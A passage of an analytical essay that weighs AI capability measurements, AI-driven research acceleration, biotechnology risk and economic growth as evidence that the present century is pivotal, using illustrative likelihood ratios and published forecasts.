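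The longest horizon estimates are no longer reliable. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admitted that her forecast already looked much too cautious. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how much time people would need for them. METR has since warned that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks.

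On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's summary of the press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

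Even a reliable horizon would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the recent doublings are easier to compare with one another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" depends partly on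 the scale.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check work in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding it for correct answers. Epoch cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

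### How much AI speeds up its own development

For the hinge claim, the most important measurements concern AI's contribution to AI research. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

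METR's own estimate followed in November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

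This estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes every developer's models. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

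Researchers also disagree about what is causing the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both views can be right only if the money went mostly to something other than training runs, such as staff or experiments.

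Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, those who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's progress only doubled. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff because its sample was small, its questions were coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

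OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that AI agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models, and OpenAI says that people are still central to its research. Naam calculates from such data that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long.

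These disagreements matter a great deal for forecasting next year's models, but the hinge argument can start from a rougher claim. Nearly all the sources support the claim that, within about six years, AI systems went from doing software tasks that take seconds to doing ones that take hours, and that they now noticeably speed up the work of the people who build them. We need the likelihood ratio for this evidence.

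### From the measurements to a pivotal time

Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. He defines transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future." Measurements of AI progress support the claim that we live at the hinge of history only if transformative AI comes soon, its effects last, and people alive now can influence those effects.

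The measurements bear most directly on whether transformative AI comes soon. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky put its probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. One of the reports he drew on considered only how long people had been trying to build transformative AI and how much they had invested, and its central estimate was 20% by 2100. Moving from 20% to two-thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, so Karnofsky was giving considerable weight to other evidence before any of the measurements above existed.

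Benchmarks are very weak evidence about whether transformative AI would settle anything lasting. A reader of Karnofsky's essays objected that an AI revolution at least as large as the industrial revolution could be one of several before civilisation reaches a stable state. If there will be ten such revolutions, and each is equally likely to be the one that brings about the stable state, the AI revolution has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so. The reader thought this could change the probability that ours is the most important century by a factor of ten or more, but make little difference to what we should do now.

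The best reply is that AI could speed up technology so much that many of the later revolutions happen in the same century. If eight of the ten do, the chance that the decisive one falls in this century is 8 in 10. Another commenter thought that revolutions as important as AI would probably follow it, but that a large share of them were quite likely to come within the century. Karnofsky agreed that AI might fit the events of many centuries into one. He still thought it much more likely that transformative AI arrives this century than that this is literally the most important century. The reader remained unconvinced, partly because he thought lock-in was unlikely and partly because he suspected that technology has a long way to go after AI.

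The same reader also doubted that people alive now are the best placed to affect the outcome, since the people who decided the world wars or the Cold War may have had more influence over who would build transformative AI. Karnofsky answered that the effects of their actions on AI were chaotic and unpredictable, whereas people closer to the event can try to influence it deliberately. A dispute over whether to slow AI development is some evidence that people can still affect its pace. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and the head of the chip company Nvidia did not. The dispute does not show that anyone can steer the result over the very long run.

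### Can AI keep speeding itself up?

The reply about later revolutions depends on a large and lasting acceleration. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that we have little reason to expect one. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will become many times more intelligent than people through accelerating growth. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

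Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
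- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit how far hardware can improve.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, in protein folding and in weather prediction.

AI progress could still accelerate even if new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the research effort that AI can supply, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the next two take 9 months and about 7 months. If each needs 2.5 times as much, they take 15 months and about 19 months. In this model, progress accelerates only if the research effort that AI supplies grows faster than the effort each doubling needs. Thorstad accepts that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

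His main example also leaves this question open. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold, or about 14% for each of roughly 21 doublings. If each doubling of computing power let AI do at least 14% more research, the process could sustain itself.

Thorstad's strongest argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, but this depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On the rating scale used in chess, a 400-point advantage means odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point advantage means about 100 to 1, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. We do not know whether ratings or odds correspond better to the ability to do research, so a direct measurement of research speed is better evidence here than any benchmark.

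METR's estimate for Anthropic comes closest to being one and is the best reply to Thorstad so far. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, although its staff changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as they saw more data. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away.

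An objection in Thorstad's paper applies to this kind of extrapolation. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended accelerating growth by pointing to how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad objected that this is only one point on a curve, and that even a sceptic can accept that growth was fast there. One year at about double speed is also a single point. We would see it at the start of a self-sustaining process, but also if a useful tool had raised productivity once. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting researchers, and that its independent contributions are smaller.

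The hinge claim does not require a full singularity, however. Even if a bottleneck limited research to ten times its present speed, people could do a century of work in ten years, enough to bring several revolutions into one lifetime. Thorstad's case weakens other parts of the argument more. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have more time to compete, so it is less likely that one system or its owners will gain the lasting control that the lock-in story requires. If it emerges late, later generations, who will know more and have more money, may be better placed to act than we are. On MacAskill's definition, they would then be the influential ones.

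### The ratio for AI progress

The likelihood ratio depends on what we compare a pivotal century with. If we compared ours with all of history, AI progress would look like very strong evidence, because no century before the twentieth had computers. But most of that strength would come from our living in a fast-technology era, which Parfit had already counted. To find out what AI adds, we should ask how much more often, among fast-technology centuries, a pivotal one would show AI progress like ours than a non-pivotal one would.

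Measured progress bears on pivotality mainly because it makes transformative AI more likely to arrive in our century. As with the signs of a fast-technology era, this limits the likelihood ratio. If transformative AI arrives in 90% of pivotal fast-technology centuries and in 15% of other fast-technology centuries, the ratio can't exceed 6 (0.9 / 0.15). If people also see progress like ours in 88% of the centuries in which it arrives, and in 8% of those in which it doesn't, because trends can fizzle out, then the probability of seeing such progress is 0.8 in a pivotal century and 0.2 in the others, a likelihood ratio of 4. All these numbers are illustrative, and the 15% matters most.

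The case for a low ratio is that we should expect technology to produce AI sooner or later, whether or not the century in which it appears is pivotal. If the AI revolution is one of several and the others also involve powerful machines, many non-pivotal centuries would contain something like it. The measured progress is also concentrated in work that computers can check, so it may be weak evidence that machines could take over research. Extrapolation has misled people before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams, starting from figures for coal output, predicted in 1909 that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

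The case for a high ratio starts from the fact that a technology can arrive for the first time only once. If the fast-technology era lasts ten centuries, at most one of them contains the arrival of transformative AI, so a typical non-pivotal century has about a 1 in 10 chance of being that one. For the century in which AI arrives not to be pivotal, it must also pass without anyone locking in their values or power. That would be surprising if the lock-in story is right, since AI is the technology that could best preserve a set of goals indefinitely. Someone who accepts that story would put the 15% much lower.

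The table shows how the result changes if we vary the 15% and leave the other figures alone.

| Share of non-pivotal fast-technology centuries with transformative AI | Ceiling | Likelihood ratio of the observed progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 15% | 6 | 4 |
| 2% | 45 | 8.3 |

The ratio can't rise above 10 even if the share is zero, because of the 8% of cases in which progress like ours leads to nothing. Better measurements could lower that 8%, but they would do little to settle the 15%, which depends on how many revolutions are still to come and whether AI would make one of them final. Similarly, Fisher and Severini find that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how history and technology work rather than about technical facts.

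With the working figure of 4, a person who has already accounted for the fast-technology era and puts the chance that our time is pivotal at 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 1 in 250. Someone who started at 10% should raise it to 31%. The full range of figures in the table gives between 1 in 600 and 1 in 120 for the first person, and between 16% and 48% for the second.

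## Separating biotechnology risk from AI

People who say that biological risk is now rising often start with AI, such as chatbots that might coach a beginner through laboratory work or programs that design new viruses. Treating this risk and AI progress as separate evidence therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. To estimate how much, we can ask what a well-informed person would think about biological risk if the AI systems of the past few years did not exist.

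### Fears older than AI

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill wrote that even a few decades ago, an altruist who cared about the far future would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Carl Shulman disputed this in a comment, saying that engineered plagues were "a grave concern of forward thinking people in the early 20th century", when states were developing biological weapons, and that many scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons also feared germ warfare. In his view, anyone who tried to list extinction risks then would have found this one, and could have worked for stronger arms control and better oversight of research.

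If Shulman is right, the fear of engineered plagues did not come from AI, so it is separate evidence. But it is weaker evidence that we live at the hinge of history. If thoughtful people have had good reason for this fear for about a century, it doesn't distinguish people alive now from those alive in 1930. MacAskill also lists technologies that people thought were more dangerous than they turned out to be, including trains, bicycles and genetically modified crops, though he admits that these are only anecdotes.

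The falling cost of reading and writing DNA is a better sign that something has changed. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by 2021. The price of DNA made to order has also fallen, though more slowly. These trends began long before chatbots could discuss biology, and they make vaccines and diagnosis cheaper as well as making it easier to cause harm. An article in *Our Picks*, Homeland Security Newswire's digest of biosecurity news, reports that, to deter bioterrorism, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering DNA.

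Virologists have also argued for years about research on dangerous pathogens. In 2011, word spread that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had altered bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. Supporters say such work shows which natural strains to watch. Critics reply that an accident could start the very pandemic the researchers hope to prevent. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, complains that academics backed Fouchier and Kawaoka "to the hilt", and is glad that DARPA, a US defence research agency, refused to fund a proposal for experiments on bat coronaviruses. Accidents also happen in ordinary laboratories, and a *BMJ* history of laboratory leaks found that they are not uncommon.

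A striking recent warning concerns mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each building block. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and some scientists think that doing so is still more than ten years away. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a technical report and an article in *Science* that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, called for a moratorium and a public dialogue.

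This warning also arose independently of chatbots. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on mirror biology, Smith (2025) traced it to a 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 article in *Wired*, both of which said that mirror life would face little threat from natural enemies. AI may affect the timing, since an estimate of ten years could be too long if AI speeds up biology as it is speeding up software.

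Institutions reacted quickly to the warning about mirror life, although the technology does not exist. The National Academies in the United States, the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not pay for research to create mirror life, and ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise American policymakers to start now on the laws and treaties that take longest. If the warning is right, people alive today have a chance to prevent a danger to everyone about ten years before it could arise.

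### What AI has added

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. In this randomised trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial does not cause disease. About half the participants could use the internet but no chatbots. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

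Few people in either group completed the three core tasks: 4 of the 77 with chatbots (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The participants with chatbots did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could modestly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

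The trial is weak evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result is therefore about 0.67 times as likely if chatbots double the odds as if they have no effect (0.64 / 0.95), and about 0.28 times as likely if they triple them. If a doubling and no effect seemed equally likely before the trial, the probability of a doubling is now 40%.

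The result may not hold for newer models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, according to the Homeland Security Newswire digest. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and better models could correct the wrong advice. But practical skill still mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and participants with chatbots thought less of them at the end than in the second week. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

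AI developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. The forum post *AI and biological risk* says the most thorough published evaluations come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which check whether their models have crossed thresholds of dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, and OpenAI did the same that summer for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Both companies called this a precaution. They had not shown that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but they could not rule it out.

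These decisions are poor evidence of how much the risk has risen. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger will act once its models do well enough on the tests, whether or not the danger is real. Models do better on the tests largely because they are better in general, so each decision adds little evidence beyond AI progress itself.

In 2026 the developers also tested what AI can do for trained scientists. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates planned better with AI than with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether a model could predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it could carry out by itself.

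Anthropic found five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Marc Eloit, a virologist quoted by Wain-Hobson, saw nothing in them that the scientists could not have done without AI, though he thought AI puts the methods within reach of more people. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence, said it was impossible to tell whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson is more suspicious, because the users in all five cases had tried to hide who they were. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

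Biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that produce DNA or protein sequences instead of text, could change the risk more than chatbots. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that such models had helped to compose a complete working genome for the first time, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that kill bacteria. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that these viruses do not infect people, but treats the result as a warning. Chatbots mainly make existing knowledge easier to use, whereas a design tool might produce something that no expert could have made, so this part of the risk would hardly exist without AI.

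### Forecasts with and without AI

Specialists in biological risk were already worried before chatbots became widely used. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which they generally gave higher probabilities of catastrophe and extinction than superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The two groups came closest on catastrophes from natural pathogens, with medians of 0.85% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters, so most of their disagreement was about the dangers that people create.

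Later surveys tried to separate AI's contribution. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then assuming that AI had gained a particular ability.

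*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, estimates only the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the trial of novices and what it implied for the risk in 2028.

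| Source | Annual risk at baseline | Assumption about AI | Annual risk on that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| GovAI, lone attackers only | 0.15% | AI gives many more science graduates the skills and plans for an attack | 1.0% |
| Parry and colleagues, median respondent | 0.3% | A new trial finds that chatbots make novices five times as likely to succeed | 0.7% |

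If we take these figures at face value, AI accounts for between 57% and 85% of the risk in the scenarios where it is a serious help. The true share could be larger, because the baseline may already include some risk from AI. In the two surveys, the baseline is the risk people expected for 2028, given whatever AI they thought would exist by then.

The estimates in the last column may also be too high. Most experts in the 2025 survey thought AI would match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If their forecasts had correctly predicted how people would react, estimates should have risen towards 1.5%. Yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. Those respondents also expected 27% of the novices with chatbots to succeed in the trial, five times the actual rate. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who replied again lowered their estimate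 of the risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They expected the success rate with chatbots to reach only 11% if someone repeated the trial in 2030.

These sources are also not independent of one another. Bridget Williams worked on both surveys and wrote the account of the 2022 tournament, and Luca Righetti is an author of both the 2025 survey and the trial. The agreement between the two baselines is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had produced them.

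### Ways in which AI may lower the risk

The same technology could help prevent epidemics. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and engineered pathogens without an internet connection. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

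Safeguards may matter as much as new tools. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline, if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safety rules and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. So experts expected AI to raise the risk a great deal mainly if governments and companies did little about it.

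### What a high risk shows

Even a large rise in these forecasts would leave them some way short of the danger that the time of perils story requires. An annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about a 26% chance over a century, but that is the chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. GovAI calculates that the rise from 0.15% to 1.0% would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths in such an epidemic, or less than 0.02% of the people alive. Civilisation would survive it, as it survived Covid-19. Only the small fraction of epidemics that could end humanity or permanently cripple it bears on the hinge claim, and nobody has data on those.

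Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on AI. MacAskill notes that Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the total existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. That leaves about one in 15 for everything else, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war and climate change.

Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis, has also challenged the assumption that high risk makes our time important. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive for 4 more centuries. If we could remove all the risk from this century but none from later ones, the expectation would rise to 5. With a risk of 1% per century, it would rise from 99 to 100, so the gain is one century in both cases. A higher risk means there is more to prevent but a shorter future to save, and the two effects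 cancel exactly.

Removing this century's risk gains us much more if the risk is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect 800 more centuries. Removing the 20% risk raises that to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries instead of one. The gain is this large only if the danger ends soon. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before it falls, removing our own century's share gains only about 28 centuries. People living in the tenth of those centuries, if humanity survives that long, could gain 200, so they would be the ones at the hinge.

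One reply to Thorstad is that we need not be sure that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it drops from 20% per century to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected gain from removing this century's risk is still about 21 centuries, because the future would be so long if the risk fell. This is a good argument for reducing the risk, but it doesn't support the hinge claim, because it leaves the probability that we live in a short time of perils at 10%.

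A defender of the hinge claim therefore has to explain why the risk will soon fall. Sagan and Parfit hoped for greater wisdom and for settlements on other planets. MacAskill thinks that settlements would help little against the most likely dangers, which come from agents who want to kill everyone, and that we may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. There is a better reason to expect biological risk to fall. Detection, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders don't require human nature to change, and people can keep these defences once they have built them. If defence against pathogens improves faster than the ability to make them, the dangerous period could last only decades.

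This reply is only half convincing. The forecasts about safeguards and the response to mirror bacteria both suggest that people can reduce biological risk now, but the evidence that the reduction will last is much weaker. A moratorium protects humanity only while people keep to it, and new methods of attack may appear in any century in which biology advances.

### The ratio for biotechnology risk

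As with AI progress, we should compare our century with other fast-technology centuries. Suppose, for illustration, that people see signs of biological danger like ours in 80% of pivotal fast-technology centuries and 40% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The first figure is below 100% because some centuries may be pivotal through lock-in and have no dangerous biology. The second is fairly high because dangerous biology, unlike the first arrival of transformative AI, can last as long as the knowledge behind it, so many centuries that are not pivotal would have it too.

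Cheap DNA synthesis, the disputed experiments, mirror bacteria and the old fear of engineered plagues are signs of biotechnology risk that don't depend on AI. More centuries would show these signs than would show both these and the AI-dependent ones. If the signs that don't depend on AI would appear in 90% of pivotal centuries and 60% of others, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Someone who has already counted AI progress as evidence should use this lower ratio, because AI progress makes the AI-dependent signs likely whether or not our time is pivotal.

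The ratio would be higher if good defences usually end periods of biological danger quickly. Few ordinary centuries would then look like ours, and using 20% instead of 40% would give a ratio of 4. The ratio would be lower if the danger tends to persist, as Thorstad suspects, and using 70% would give only 1.1. It could even fall below 1 if the risk stays high forever, because that would make a vast future unlikely, and the hinge claim needs one.

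A person who has already accounted for the fast-technology era and puts the chance that our time is pivotal at 10% should raise it to 18% using the working figure of 2, or to 14% using 1.5. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would move to 1 in 500 using 2, or to about 1 in 670 using 1.5.

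## Weighing the evidence from accelerating growth

People who cite economic growth as evidence that we live at the hinge of history make two claims. One is that the world economy is growing too fast to keep up this pace, so our era must be rare. This needs little more than arithmetic. The other is that growth has sped up for thousands of years and will soon speed up again. That claim depends on guesses about the ancient world and on what AI turns out to be able to do.

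### Why fast growth cannot last

MacAskill takes the argument from the economist Robin Hanson, and thinks it is the strongest reason to believe that our time is unusually influential. World output was growing by about 3.5% a year when he wrote in 2020. Even if growth slowed to 2% a year and stayed there, after 10,000 years the economy would be about 10^86 times its present size, or 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at anything like the present rate must therefore end within 10,000 years, which is a short time if civilisation lasts for millions of years.

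Growth will probably slow long before 1,000 years have passed. If it continued at 2% a year, the economy would by then be about 400 million times larger. If the population stayed at about 8 billion, every 20 people would produce as much as the whole world does today.

One objection is that economic output is not made of atoms. MacAskill notes that the American economy became more efficient and grew by about 50% in 20 years without using more energy. He also admits that wealth is hard to compare over very long periods, because new goods appear and others, such as dodo meat, can no longer be bought at any price. Efficiency can delay the limit, but people could escape it only by finding more and more value in each atom for thousands of years. The figure of 10^19 is so large that the conclusion would hold even if our measurements of output were hugely wrong.

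### The ratio for living in a fast-growth era

To turn this into a likelihood ratio, suppose that the most influential century could be any of 100,000, the number behind MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that growth is fast in only 100 of those centuries, the 10,000 years that the argument allows, and that the most influential century has a 10% chance of being among them. If ours is the most influential century, the probability that we see fast growth is then 10%. If it isn't, the probability is about 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 100, which raises MacAskill's prior to about 1 in 1,000.

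We get the same answer by sharing the 10% equally among the 100 fast-growth centuries, so the length of the future doesn't matter here. If civilisation lasted ten times as long, the prior would be ten times lower, but fast-growth centuries would also be ten times rarer, so the ratio would be ten times higher. The result depends only on the chance that the most influential century is a fast-growth one and on how many fast-growth centuries there are.

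| Chance that the most influential century has fast growth | If 100 centuries have fast growth | If 10 centuries have fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

MacAskill chose 10% to show how much follows from even a cautious guess, and there is a good reason to go higher. If the long-run future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, such as AI or a terrible weapon, then the most influential century is likely to be one in which people invent a lot. If half of all important inventions come during the fast-growth era, any particular critical invention has a 50% chance of coming then. And if growth must slow within 1,000 years, the right-hand column is more accurate. So the growth argument alone can provide most of the evidence needed to overcome MacAskill's tiny prior.

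The more important of MacAskill's two caveats is that growth is fast in all 100 centuries of the fast-growth era, so the argument can't favour ours over the other 99. Someone who already knows she lives in that era learns nothing more from the growth rate, so her likelihood ratio is 1. This matters a great deal to donors, who could leave their money to people living two centuries from now, when growth may still be fast. The argument supports Parfit's claim about the next few centuries much better than it supports a claim about people alive now.

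His other caveat is that rapid change may make it harder to use our influence. In a stable world, people who care about the distant future can fund very long projects that nobody else wants to fund. When technology changes quickly, they lose this advantage because nobody can plan reliably for 200 years ahead. This would reduce influence in MacAskill's sense, but not present pivotality.

Multiplying Ord's prior of 1 in 20 by the ratio of 100 for fast growth would count largely the same growth twice. That prior is already a hundred times higher than the one he gets by counting centuries, and the whole difference comes from population growth. Similarly, someone who has counted Parfit's point about the speed of technological change has already counted this ratio.

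### Growth that speeds itself up

A claim about our own century needs something more specific than a high growth rate. The best candidate is the claim that growth is about to accelerate again, which usually rests on a simple equation:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Here Y is the size of the economy, t is time, a is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^B. When B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, as with money in a savings account at a fixed interest rate. When B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate.

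A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If B is 0.5 and the economy's next doubling takes 20 years, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the three doublings after that take about 14, 10 and 7 years. The lengths of all the infinitely many doublings add up to only about 68 years (20 / (1 − 0.707)). After 66 years the economy would have doubled ten times, to about 1,000 times its present size. The date depends heavily on B, since the total would be about 300 years if B were 0.1 and 40 years if it were 1.

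No economy can become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. The economist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually exceed any limit, and another to say that it will do so before Christmas. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes the joke but argues that we should take the equation seriously. An equation that wrongly predicts infinite output can still correctly predict that output will become enormous.

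There is also a good explanation of why growth might have followed this equation for most of history. The economist Michael Kremer set it out in 1993, building on earlier work by Ronald Lee, and it has four steps:

1. A larger population contains more people who think of useful ideas, such as better ways to grow wheat.
2. Everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough or a field, so each idea benefits the whole population.
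3. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so better technology mostly led to more people instead of richer ones.
4. The larger population then has more ideas, and the process repeats at a faster rate.

In the simplest version, doubling the number of people doubles the rate of new ideas, so population also grows twice as fast and B is 1.

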